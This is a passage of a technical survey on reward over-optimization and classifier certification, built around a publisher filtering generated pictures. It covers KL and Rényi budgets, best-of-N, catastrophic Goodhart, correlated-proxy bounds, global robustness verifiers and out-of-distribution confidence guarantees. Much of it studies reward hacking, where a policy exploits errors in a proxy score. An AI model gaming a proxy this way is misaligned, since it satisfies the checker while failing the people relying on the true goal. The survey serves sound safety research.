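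For a suitable β, InferenceTimePessimism comes within a constant factor of the limit that applies to all methods. Its guarantee also doesn't get worse as N grows. Choosing that β requires knowing C and ε², and the publisher usually won't know them.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on questions with known answers. The table compares it with best-of-N for N = 8,192, using four reward models. The figures are percentage improvements in accuracy over the unoptimized model.

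| Task | Method | OASST, 1.4B | GEMMA-RM, 2B | LLAMA-RM, 3B | ARMO-RM, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Pessimism | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| GSM8K | Best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| MMLU | Pessimism | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MMLU | Best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MATH | Pessimism | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| MATH | Best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |

Pessimism did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are not statistically significant, and the results use the best β for each case. Pessimism helped most clearly with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, a set of elementary school math problems, where best-of-N did worse than no selection.

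Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because each answer is either right or wrong. In that case, their theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal if N is chosen well. The publisher's pictures are likewise either suitable or unsuitable, so the publisher may gain more from choosing N carefully than from switching algorithms.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects to the measure of success. If the goal is a high win rate, where the output beats a comparison output as often as possible, a well-tuned best-of-N is already optimal. Best-of-N is still vulnerable to reward hacking when N is too large, so the paper proposes a simpler regularized version whose performance doesn't fall as N grows. Win rate ignores how bad a losing output is, so it is a poor measure for a publisher mainly worried about the occasional very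 unsuitable picture.

The publisher might also use a classifier as a filter and rank the remaining pictures by a separate quality score. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) adapts the pessimistic method to learned constraints such as this filter. The adapted method clips the quality score to a fixed range, so that a few extreme scores can't dominate, and penalizes coverage relative to the outputs that pass the filter. Since every wrongly accepted output passes, if only a tenth of the reference policy's outputs pass, wrongly accepted outputs are ten times as common among those as among all its outputs, and the bounds have to use 10p instead of p.

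Reviewers can label outputs from a policy other than the reference policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the loss using the score's error on the labeled outputs and a coverage factor, which measures how well those outputs cover the policies that training might move toward. This factor can be unbounded if labeling almost never samples the outputs that training favors, so the paper focuses on choosing outputs to label that keep it small.

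### Over-optimization and the amount of data

Before these proofs, most of the evidence about divergence budgets came from experiments. In their study of over-optimization, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels.

The gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-N and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to each setup. The best-of-N formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000.

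Gao and colleagues also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimization. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Its effect resembled stopping training early, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

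More training data for the proxy generally gave better gold scores, but they found no clear formula for the relationship. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They assume that the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The policy learns about them from M comparisons between pairs of responses, and only a share a of all responses is admissible for any given prompt. With a KL budget of K, the average gain over the reference policy is at most

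σ√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2aM))).

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. First, a policy within K of a reference policy that does not depend on the rewards can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2aM are admissible on average. The policy has no information about any other response, so at best it picks the highest of about 2aM normal draws, which exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2aM)) on average.

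A KL budget much above ln(1 + 2aM) therefore can't bring further gains, and it gives the policy more room to exploit errors in the proxy. When aM is large, doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful budget by only about 0.7. Raising that budget from 6 to 12 takes about 400 times as much data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached for any N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(ln M) plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different from √(ln M). For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) fit significantly better than all three alternatives when the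 labels contained no noise.

The same pattern appeared when they replaced best-of-N with a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates KL-regularized training. It also held when label noise changed about a third of the comparisons, though the fits were somewhat worse. But they trained no policy by reinforcement learning, and they used a gold model in place of human judgment throughout.

The formula also limits only the average gain, so it doesn't prevent losses. It assumes that rewards are independent and normally distributed, which is a poor match for the publisher's problem, where the harm from one unsuitable picture can outweigh the benefit of many slightly better ones. The result is less useful for calculating a safe budget than as a warning that a larger budget needs far more labels.

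### Scores with heavy tails

A KL budget can fail completely if the score sometimes takes extreme values. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail, then for any average score, however high, there is a policy that reaches it with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

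Suppose the score exceeds one million with probability 10⁻¹⁸ under the reference policy, and a new policy raises that probability to 10⁻⁴ but otherwise behaves the same. The average score rises by about 100, but the KL divergence is only about 0.003. If the extreme scores come from errors and the true reward has a light tail, the average true reward barely changes, because 99.99% of the outputs are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*. The name is somewhat misleading, since the new policy isn't necessarily harmful; it is just no better than the reference policy despite its much higher average score.

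Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents this failure, and the publisher's classifier gives scores between 0 and 1. The publisher would lose this protection by training the policy on the unbounded value that the network computes before converting it to that range. A bounded score still allows the policy described earlier, which returns wrongly accepted outputs 48% of the time at a KL of 6.

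Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's average true reward grow without limit. For best-of-N, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that if the errors are no more spread out than a normal distribution with variance v, the selected output's score exceeds its true reward on average by at most the average bias plus √(2v ln N). With v = 1, the second term is 3.7 for N = 1,000 and 5.3 for N = 1,000,000.

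The weak point is the assumption that the score's error is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward has a standard normal distribution and the error averages zero at every level of true reward. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary outputs (those with true reward between −1 and 1) and is zero for all others. Selecting for very high scores then picks ordinary outputs with large errors, and the average true reward returns to zero. They think some such dependence also explains why Gao and colleagues saw true performance decline even though reward models appear to have light tails.

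Their evidence on tails comes from two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 replies written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, while one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Giving the best text they found in 1% of replies would have required a KL of about 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find worse cases, and they could examine only a tiny part of all possible text.

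Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi budget, which includes a cap on C, can keep the rise in the average score finite even with heavy tails. The tail must fall at least as fast as e^(−t^θ), up to scaling, for some positive θ. Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, with a gain that grows roughly as (ln N)^(1/θ). In their experiments with language models, stronger Rényi penalties brought the proxy and gold rewards into closer agreement than a KL penalty did. The guarantees limit how far the score can inflate but don't ensure that the true reward improves.

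### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Even if the publisher doesn't know the classifier's error rate, they may be able to estimate how closely the classifier's score, which is the proxy, correlates with the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from this correlation, ρ, measured over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. The method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst-case reward function among all those that have correlation ρ with the proxy.

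The worst case has an explicit formula. Rescale the proxy so that its average is 0 and its variance 1 under the reference policy, and let g be its average under the optimized policy. The true reward then improves by at least

ρg − √(1 − ρ²) · √(C − 1 − g²)

standard deviations, where C compares how often the two policies visit each situation and action. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and training raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations. With C = 6, the guaranteed improvement is about 1.4. The guarantee disappears once C exceeds about 22, even though a correlation of 0.9 sounds high.

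Liu and colleagues compared their method with the earlier ORPO, which penalizes the same kind of movement but optimizes a single fixed proxy. They used five test environments, including traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar management and language model training. Their method's policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's and remained competitive on the true reward.

The results depend on ρ, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. They trained policies with several values and kept the value that gave the best worst-case return. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar.

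The guarantee also requires that the policy never do anything the reference policy never does, because the correlation doesn't limit the reward for such behavior. This resembles confinement, but to the reference policy's behavior instead of the certified region. Some trained policies still reached situations that the reference policy never reaches, partly because the network estimating the ratio between the policies had too little training to recognize them. Liu and colleagues excluded those runs from the worst-case returns and reported their frequency separately, so the returns may understate the danger.

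### Catastrophic outcomes under strong optimization

All these bounds weaken as the policy moves farther. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the case with no limit. Their agent knows its environment and chooses whatever policy maximizes a fixed proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. They ask how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain to keep the average result above a safety threshold.

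The lower bound is D/α bits. Here α is the largest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is the gap between the safety threshold and the value an agent would achieve by optimizing a goal unrelated to the true one. We divide by α because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify enough good outcomes for some to be within reach.

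Suppose true rewards lie between −1 and 1, the threshold is 0.5, and optimizing an unrelated goal yields at most about 0.001 after allowing for its variability. D is then about 4 bits. If α is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits of information about the true reward. Four million yes-or-no labels could in principle supply that, so the theorem is alarming only if realistic numbers are much larger, as Marklund and colleagues argue they are. In their example of a coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

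Certificates add none of this information, because the engineer computes them from the classifier.

The main objection to the theorem is that it assumes the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real classifiers are useful because they generalize. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with identical rewards, but they still assume independence between groups and leave other kinds of generalization to future work. The theorem also concerns an agent that can find the best policy in a complex environment, which is very different from a network that generates images.

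*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, defines catastrophe without referring to the best or worst possible result. It compares the agent's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and with the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. Performance is more catastrophic the closer it is to the value of that simple course of events. This distinguishes an agent that undoes much of what people have built from one that is only disappointing.

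Marklund and colleagues also prove an encouraging result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, some combination of proxy and KL penalty strength does better than the best policy chosen without any information, however few bits the designer can communicate. The theorem proves only that such a combination exists, so the designer still has to find the right strength without being able to observe the true reward. A tighter limit also gives up some of the value that a more capable agent could have produced.

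## Guarantees that hold over the whole input space

A divergence budget keeps the policy near its starting point. The publisher could instead look for a guarantee about the classifier that holds for every possible picture, and so applies whatever the policy produces. One candidate is global robustness, which means small changes to any picture leave the verdict unchanged. Another is guaranteed low confidence, which means the classifier never assigns high confidence to inputs far from its training data.

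### Why global robustness needs an exception

The obvious definition extends the pointwise certificate to every input. For a fixed distance r, it requires that

for all x and y with d(x, y) ≤ r, f(x) = f(y).

Only a classifier that gives every picture the same verdict can meet this requirement. If a classifier accepts one picture and rejects another, we can blend the first into the second in steps no longer than r. No step may change the verdict, so both pictures must get the same verdict, which is a contradiction. The argument also works for text, because a series of single edits can turn any text into any other.

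A usable definition therefore has to exempt inputs near the decision boundary. Leino and colleagues let the classifier abstain, so two inputs within r of each other may get different labels only if at least one of those labels is "abstain". *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses a confidence threshold τ, where confidence is the probability the classifier gives its top class. If the confidence at x exceeds τ, every input within r of x must have the same class as x. A follow-up, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026), relaxes this condition. Its symmetric version forbids a change of class between two inputs within r of each other only if the confidence exceeds τ at both. The paper calls the 2024 version asymmetric.

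They compare the two versions on a classifier with a single input x, which gives one class the score x and the other the score 0. Its confidence exceeds 0.75 when x is above about 1.1 or below about −1.1. A change of 1.5 can move x from 1.1 to −0.4, where the classifier prefers the other class with a confidence of 0.6. This violates the asymmetric version but not the symmetric one, because inputs assigned to different classes with confidence above 0.75 are at least about 2.2 apart.

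The asymmetric version is more useful to the publisher. If it holds, every picture the classifier accepts with confidence above τ has a pointwise certificate of radius r, and nobody has to run a verifier on it. Under the symmetric version, such a picture could still be within r of one the classifier weakly rejects.

### Networks with a built-in limit on how fast scores change

Leino and colleagues build global robustness into the network. They use an upper bound Kᵢ on the *Lipschitz constant* of each class score fᵢ, which is the most the score can change per unit of distance:

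|fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y)| ≤ Kᵢ · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Let j be the class with the highest score at x. They add an extra class, "abstain", with the score

max over i ≠ j of [fᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)r].

Within distance r of x, the leading class's score can fall by at most Kⱼr and a rival's score can rise by at most Kᵢr. If the leading class also beats "abstain" at x, no rival can overtake it within that distance. Suppose "accept" scores 2.0, "reject" scores 0.5, and both constants are 1. With r = 0.5, "abstain" scores 1.5 and the network accepts the picture. With r = 1, "abstain" scores 2.5 and the network abstains.

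Certified neighborhoods with different labels can't overlap, so two inputs with different labels other than "abstain" must be more than 2r apart.

Leino and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of a whole network by multiplying the spectral norms of its layers. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Five layers with a spectral norm of 2 give a bound of 32, even if the five together never stretch any input that much. For ordinary networks, the bound is usually too large to certify anything, so Leino and colleagues train with the extra "abstain" class in place. Because "abstain" is never the correct label, training penalizes the network whenever the bound is too large to certify a correct answer.

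If one network can certify a finite set of inputs using a separate Lipschitz bound for each neighborhood, then some network can provably certify the same set using one global bound, although training may not find it. On MNIST, a method that uses a global bound correctly classified and certified 63% of test digits at a Euclidean radius of 1.58.

The guarantee depends on computing the spectral norms correctly. A common method, power iteration, repeatedly applies a layer to a vector and measures how much the layer stretches it. A layer can't stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm, so too few iterations give an underestimate, and the classifier may then certify inputs that aren't robust. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that earlier implementations were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit.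 They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker that proves a program meets its specification.

### The lowest confidence at which a classifier is robust

Most classifiers have no built-in limit on how much a small input change can shift their scores, so the confidence needed to rule out a change of class has to be computed. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) defines confidence as the margin between the top score and the next one. Its *minimal globally robust bound* is the smallest margin δ such that no allowed change alters the class of any input with a margin of at least δ.

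Their tool, VHAGaR, bounds δ from above and below. An attack searches for pairs of inputs in which a small change flips a confident verdict, and each pair raises the lower bound. A mixed-integer optimizer then narrows the gap between the lower and upper bounds until they meet or time runs out. The allowed changes include brightness, rotation, shifts and blacked-out patches, as well as small changes to every pixel. VHAGaR can also search only for changes that flip the verdict to one chosen class. The publisher could use this to find the margin above which no small change turns a rejected picture into an accepted one.

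With a three-hour limit, the average gap between VHAGaR's two bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, an existing verifier. One test on an MNIST network checked whether a black 3-by-3-pixel square in the middle of the image could turn a 2 into a 3, and VHAGaR found the exact bound.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also estimated δ by testing samples. VHAGaR's lower bound was on average 9.2 times higher than the bound from dataset images and 25.6 times higher than the bound from random inputs, so the classifiers could be fooled at much higher confidence than testing samples had shown. Some of the inputs that establish VHAGaR's bound may be meaningless noise, because the definition covers every possible image. A publisher should still want to know about them, because a generator can also produce noise.

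### Verifying two runs of a network together

Verifying global robustness requires comparing two runs of the network because both inputs are unknown, whereas a pointwise certificate involves only one unknown input near a known one. The simplest approach, self-composition, copies the network, requires the two inputs to be close, and uses a standard verifier to check whether the copies can disagree with high confidence. Athavale and colleagues' 2024 method does this with Marabou, but they tested it only on networks with up to 15 ReLU units.

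Their 2026 tool, TwoSafe, also tracks the difference between the two runs. It represents a set of inputs as a *zonotope*, a center plus a weighted sum of variables that each range from −1 to 1. Suppose the network has one input between 0 and 1, and r is 0.1. TwoSafe writes the two inputs as

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c.

Each can take any value from 0 to 1, but their difference is 0.05(b − c), which never exceeds 0.1 in size. Without the shared variable a, the difference could be as large as 1.

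TwoSafe then passes both sets through the network layer by layer. A ReLU unit whose sign is uncertain adds a new variable for the approximation error. At each layer, the tool bounds the difference directly, which is more precise than subtracting one set from the other. At the output, it solves small linear programs to check whether the two runs could choose different classes with confidence above τ. If it can't rule this out, it halves the range of one variable and analyzes each half. This leaves a small overlap, so the halves together still cover every pair, whereas cutting the input space in two would miss pairs with one input on each side of the cut.

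The table shows some of TwoSafe's results, with a limit of two hours (7,200 seconds) per problem. The networks predict whether law students will pass the bar exam, classify particles at CERN, advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and recognize a person's activity from body sensors.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | Change r | Confidence τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
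| Bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Proved, 1.5 s | Proved, 2.0 s |
| Particles | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | Proved, 58 s |
| Particles | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved, 0.7 s | Proved, 38 s |
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timeout | Proved, 6,914 s |
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | Proved, 6,742 s | Proved, 6,355 s |
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 182 s | Proved, 146 s |
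| Activity | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved, 1.4 s | Proved, 11 s |
| Activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample, 11 s |
| Activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | Proved, 11 s |

The number of units doesn't predict the running time well. The activity network is the largest, but TwoSafe proved its properties without any splits. That network's developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier. The smaller collision-avoidance network, with six layers of 50 units, needed 168,798 splits for the symmetric proof at τ = 0.6. A higher τ usually makes the proof faster because the network is confident enough on fewer inputs for the property to apply.

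A guarantee can also be vacuous, meaning that it holds only because no input reaches confidence τ. Athavale and colleagues warn about this and look for at least one input above τ while TwoSafe runs. They found one for every network except the collision-avoidance network, so the proofs for that network may be vacuous. Those proofs also cover only part of the network's input space, because three of the five input variables are restricted to intervals no wider than 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1.

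The publisher can check for this problem by counting how many test pictures and policy outputs exceed τ. A proof at τ = 0.99 has little use if only 2% of the accepted pictures reach that confidence. Optimization tends to raise the share above τ because it pushes scores up.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines global robustness without a confidence threshold, requiring that a change of at most r in the input never move an output by more than δ. Its tool, SABRE, splits on the sign of the difference between a neuron's values on the original and changed inputs, whereas earlier methods split on the sign of a neuron's value on one input. On 817 problems, including some with image networks for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, SABRE solved more than those methods did, and faster. It still relies on approximation, so it sometimes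 can't determine whether a network is robust.

A proof of this kind also limits score changes over longer distances. A straight path of length d splits into ⌈d/r⌉ steps of length at most r, and the score changes by at most δ on each step. With r = 0.01 and δ = 0.02, the score can change by at most 0.2 over a distance of 0.1.

### From stable scores to correct scores

A classifier can be globally robust and still be badly wrong. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the good outputs lie between 0 and 2, but the score also rises along a ramp beyond x = 4, and it never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance. Suppose the classifier accepts outputs with scores above 0.5, rejects those below −0.5, and abstains on the rest. Any accepted output is more than 1 unit away from any rejected one, so the classifier is globally robust at r = 1. It still accepts every output above x = 5, including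 x = 10, which has the highest score.

To get from stability to correctness, the publisher has to assume something about the true property as well. Suppose an ideal reviewer could give every picture a true suitability score t(x) between 0 and 1. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the classifier's score s, and L* the Lipschitz constant of t. At an anchor x that reviewers have checked, suppose the classifier's error |s(x) − t(x)| is at most ε. For any picture y at distance d from x, the triangle inequality gives

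|s(y) − t(y)| ≤ |s(y) − s(x)| + |s(x) − t(x)| + |t(x) − t(y)|.

The first term is at most L·d and the last is at most L*·d, so

error at y ≤ ε + (L + L*)·d.

With ε = 0.05, L = L* = 1 and a tolerance of 0.5, the distance d can be at most 0.45/2 = 0.225. Within that distance of the anchor, a picture with a score of 1 has a true suitability of at least 0.5. Beyond that distance, the bound no longer rules out larger errors, though the classifier may not make them.

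Unlike a pointwise certificate, this inequality concerns correctness. But about two thirds of CIFAR-10 test images are at least 2.84 from every training image in Euclidean distance. For the inequality to guarantee an error within 0.5 at that distance, L + L* could be at most 0.16.

The publisher can lower L by training a smoother network, but L* depends on the world. Even if L were 0, meaning the classifier gave every picture the same score, d could be at most 0.45 if L* is 1. Reviewers can't establish an upper bound on L* by comparing pictures, because each pair they judge gives only a lower bound, |t(x) − t(y)|/d(x, y), and the next pair could give a higher one.

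For text, the inequality usually holds trivially. Changing "not" to "now" in the warning about berries takes one edit and could change the true score from 1 to 0, so L* is at least 1 per edit. The bound on the error after one edit is then at least 1.05, but scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

### Overconfidence far from the training data

Many of the outputs a policy might exploit are far from any anchor, where the inequality is useless. If the classifier were guaranteed to be unsure about these outputs, the publisher could reject them without knowing whether they are suitable, but ordinary networks are often confident about them.

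*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost every input x, a classifier built from ReLU layers gives some class a probability at αx that approaches 1 as the factor α grows.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. A ray from the origin through x eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, every class score changes at a constant rate along the ray, so the gap between the top score and the others keeps growing. If a two-class network's gap grows by 0.1 per unit of distance, its confidence is 73% after about 10 units, when the gap is 1, and 99.995% after about 100 units, when the gap is 10. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same linear function in any region, a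 condition Hein and colleagues expect almost any normally trained network to meet.

The theorem doesn't determine which class the classifier predicts. Along some rays, the classifier's confidence in "accept" approaches 100%, and a policy trained on the score would follow those rays.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Their remedy is a training method that mixes noise images into each batch and lowers the classifier's highest confidence in a neighborhood of each one. This reduced overconfidence in their experiments but comes with no guarantee.

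They also prove that a radial basis function network avoids the problem. This kind of network computes its scores from bumps centered on the training points. Far from all of those points, every bump is close to zero, so all classes get nearly the same probability.

### A classifier that is provably unsure far away

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, give an ordinary network a similar property. They fit two probability densities, one to the training pictures and one to a broad collection of unrelated images. For the publisher's two classes, the combined classifier gives "accept" the probability

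p(x) = [c(x)·p_in(x) + ½·p_out(x)] / [p_in(x) + p_out(x)],

where c(x) is the network's own probability for "accept", p_in is the density of training pictures and p_out is the density of unrelated images. (With M classes, ½ becomes 1/M.) Suppose c(x) is 0.99. If x is 100 times denser under p_in than under p_out, the result is about 0.985. If it is 100 times denser under p_out, the result is about 0.505.

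Each density is a sum of 100 Gaussians. The guarantee requires every Gaussian in p_out, the density for unrelated images, to be wider than every Gaussian in p_in, the density for training images. A narrow Gaussian falls off faster than a wide one, so at a large enough distance p_out is much larger than p_in, and p(x) approaches one half. Meinke and Hein chose Gaussians because other generative models can assign high density to inputs far from their data.

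Their theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which p(x) is at most (1 + η)/2. In the simplest case, each density is a single Gaussian in n dimensions, and both have the same center, with standard deviations σ for the training pictures and θ for the unrelated images. The distance is then

√( 2[n ln(θ/σ) + ln(1/η)] / (1/σ² − 1/θ²) ).

The general bound adds terms for the distances between the centers and for the distance from the nearest training picture to its center. These are distances in a rescaled space, where a given change counts for more in directions where training pictures rarely vary.

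The publisher also has to raise its acceptance threshold above 0.5. Mixing in one half never moves p(x) to the other side of 0.5, so the current rule would still accept any picture that the network accepted. With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier accepts a picture only if it is more than four times denser under p_in than under p_out, however high c(x) is. The classifier is then guaranteed to reject every distant output, including any that training might produce later.

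This would fix the one-dimensional example. Suppose both Gaussians are centered at 2, and the narrow one has a standard deviation of 1 and the wide one 20. A threshold of 0.9 then rejects every output more than 1.8 from the center. That includes all the wrongly accepted outputs, which lie above 4, but also the good outputs below 0.2. If the classifier's mistakes had been between 1 and 3, the guarantee wouldn't have removed any of them.

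Meinke and Hein's formula also bounds confidence over a whole neighborhood. They used it to find neighborhoods of random noise images in which their classifier's confidence provably stays below 1.1/M. They searched the same neighborhoods for inputs that other detectors of unfamiliar images would classify as familiar. Every other method failed on at least one dataset, even though noise should be the easiest case.

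### Outputs at middle distances

In high dimensions, there can be a wide gap between the training data and the region where the guarantee holds. With n = 3,072 (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image), σ = 1, θ = 2 and η = 0.01, the formula gives a distance of 75.4. Almost all points drawn from the narrow Gaussian are between 52 and 59 from its center. A picture at a distance between 60 and 75 is farther out than nearly all the training data, but p_in is still at least 100 times larger than p_out, so the combined classifier returns the network's score almost unchanged. The switch from the network's score to one half happens within about 0.2 units.

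A generator trained to make believable pictures may produce most of its outputs in this range or closer. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the generated digits that fooled certified classifiers looked real to people, and a density fitted to digits might not separate them from real ones. The guarantee is better suited to stopping a generator that drifts into noise.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, try to close the gap by starting from unrelated images that may resemble the training data. They use interval bound propagation to compute an upper bound on the classifier's confidence in a small neighborhood of each image, and train the classifier to lower these bounds. In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier is given a picture of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of its ten classes. No change of up to 0.01 per pixel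 can raise its confidence in any class above 22.7%. Meinke and Hein's classifier becomes overconfident in the same neighborhood.

These certificates are also pointwise, but they are centered on unrelated images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the certified limits also tend to be low around images from datasets not used in training. This is evidence only about those datasets, and a generator's outputs may differ from all of them.

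Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, combine the two approaches in a method called ProoD. A small second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability q(x) that x belongs to the classifier's task. With K classes, the combined probability of class y is

q(x)·c_y(x) + (1 − q(x))/K,

where c_y(x) is the main network's probability for y. The main network's probability never exceeds 1, so an upper limit on q in a neighborhood gives an upper limit on confidence there. If q stays below 0.2 and there are two classes, the confidence stays below 0.6. Only the discriminator has to be small enough to verify, and the main network can have any design.

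ProoD also forces the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. Along almost every ray, the values feeding into that layer grow without limit, which drives q toward 0 and the confidence toward 1/K.

ProoD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network and 87.39% for Bitterwolf and colleagues' method when Meinke and colleagues retrained it. Its guarantees are much weaker than its ordinary performance. ProoD gave a CIFAR-10 picture higher confidence than a photograph of a house number in 98.3% of random pairs. If an attacker can change every pixel of the house number by up to 0.01, the guaranteed figure is 53.3%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. For a classifier of animal photographs tested against pictures of cars, the two figures were 99.9% and 65.7%.

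The publisher would need a fixed threshold, which is a harder test. Meinke and colleagues set a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images and found that no current method, including theirs, could prove a useful limit on how many altered out-of-distribution images it would accept. The discriminator is also a learned classifier, so a generator trained on the combined score would be rewarded for fooling the discriminator too.

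In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The scores of the ordinary classes are weighted sums of the network's last-layer features. The extra class uses the squares of those features with positive weights, so its score grows faster than the others as the features grow. They prove that the extra class has the highest score far enough out along almost every ray. The publisher could therefore reject any picture assigned to the extra class without choosing a new confidence threshold.

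The extra class may win only at large distances. For example, if an ordinary score grows as 2t with distance t and the extra score as 0.05t², the extra class wins only beyond t = 40. Neither this theorem nor the similar one for ProoD gives the distance at which its guarantee takes effect. Pixel values have a fixed range, so that distance could lie beyond any possible picture. Meinke and Hein's explicit bound is more useful here because the publisher can compute the distance and check how many possible or generated pictures lie beyond it.

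Rashid and colleagues also note that layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a network, keeps the class scores bounded and so prevents the confidence from approaching 1 along a ray. The bound may still be too high to help, since with two classes a score gap of 5 gives a confidence of 99.3%.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) takes a more direct approach by computing which inputs the network classifies as familiar. An earlier tool, INVPROP, encloses that set in a larger region, so everything outside the region is a certified outlier. The paper introduces PREMAP2, which also finds a smaller region entirely inside the set. Only inputs between the two regions remain undecided, and this holds at any distance from the data.

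The test network had two inputs and two hidden layers of 200 units. PREMAP2 found an inner region about 0.9 times the size of the true set in 6.9 seconds and an outer region about 1.1 times its size in 2.9 seconds. A picture has thousands of inputs, and the number of pieces needed to describe such a set can grow very quickly as inputs are added. The certificates also describe what the network classifies as familiar, so if it wrongly classifies an unsuitable picture as familiar, PREMAP2 may correctly certify that picture as a non-outlier.

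## Verifying everything a trained generator can output

A guarantee over the whole input space has to hold even for noise images that the publisher's generator will never produce. The engineer can narrow the problem by starting from the generator's latent values. For fixed weights, every picture the generator can produce is G(z) for some latent vector z. Joining the generator to the classifier gives one larger network that takes z as input and returns the score s(G(z)). The engineer then tries to prove that

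s(G(z)) > 0.5 for every z in Z,

where Z is the *latent box*, which gives each latent value a lower and an upper limit.

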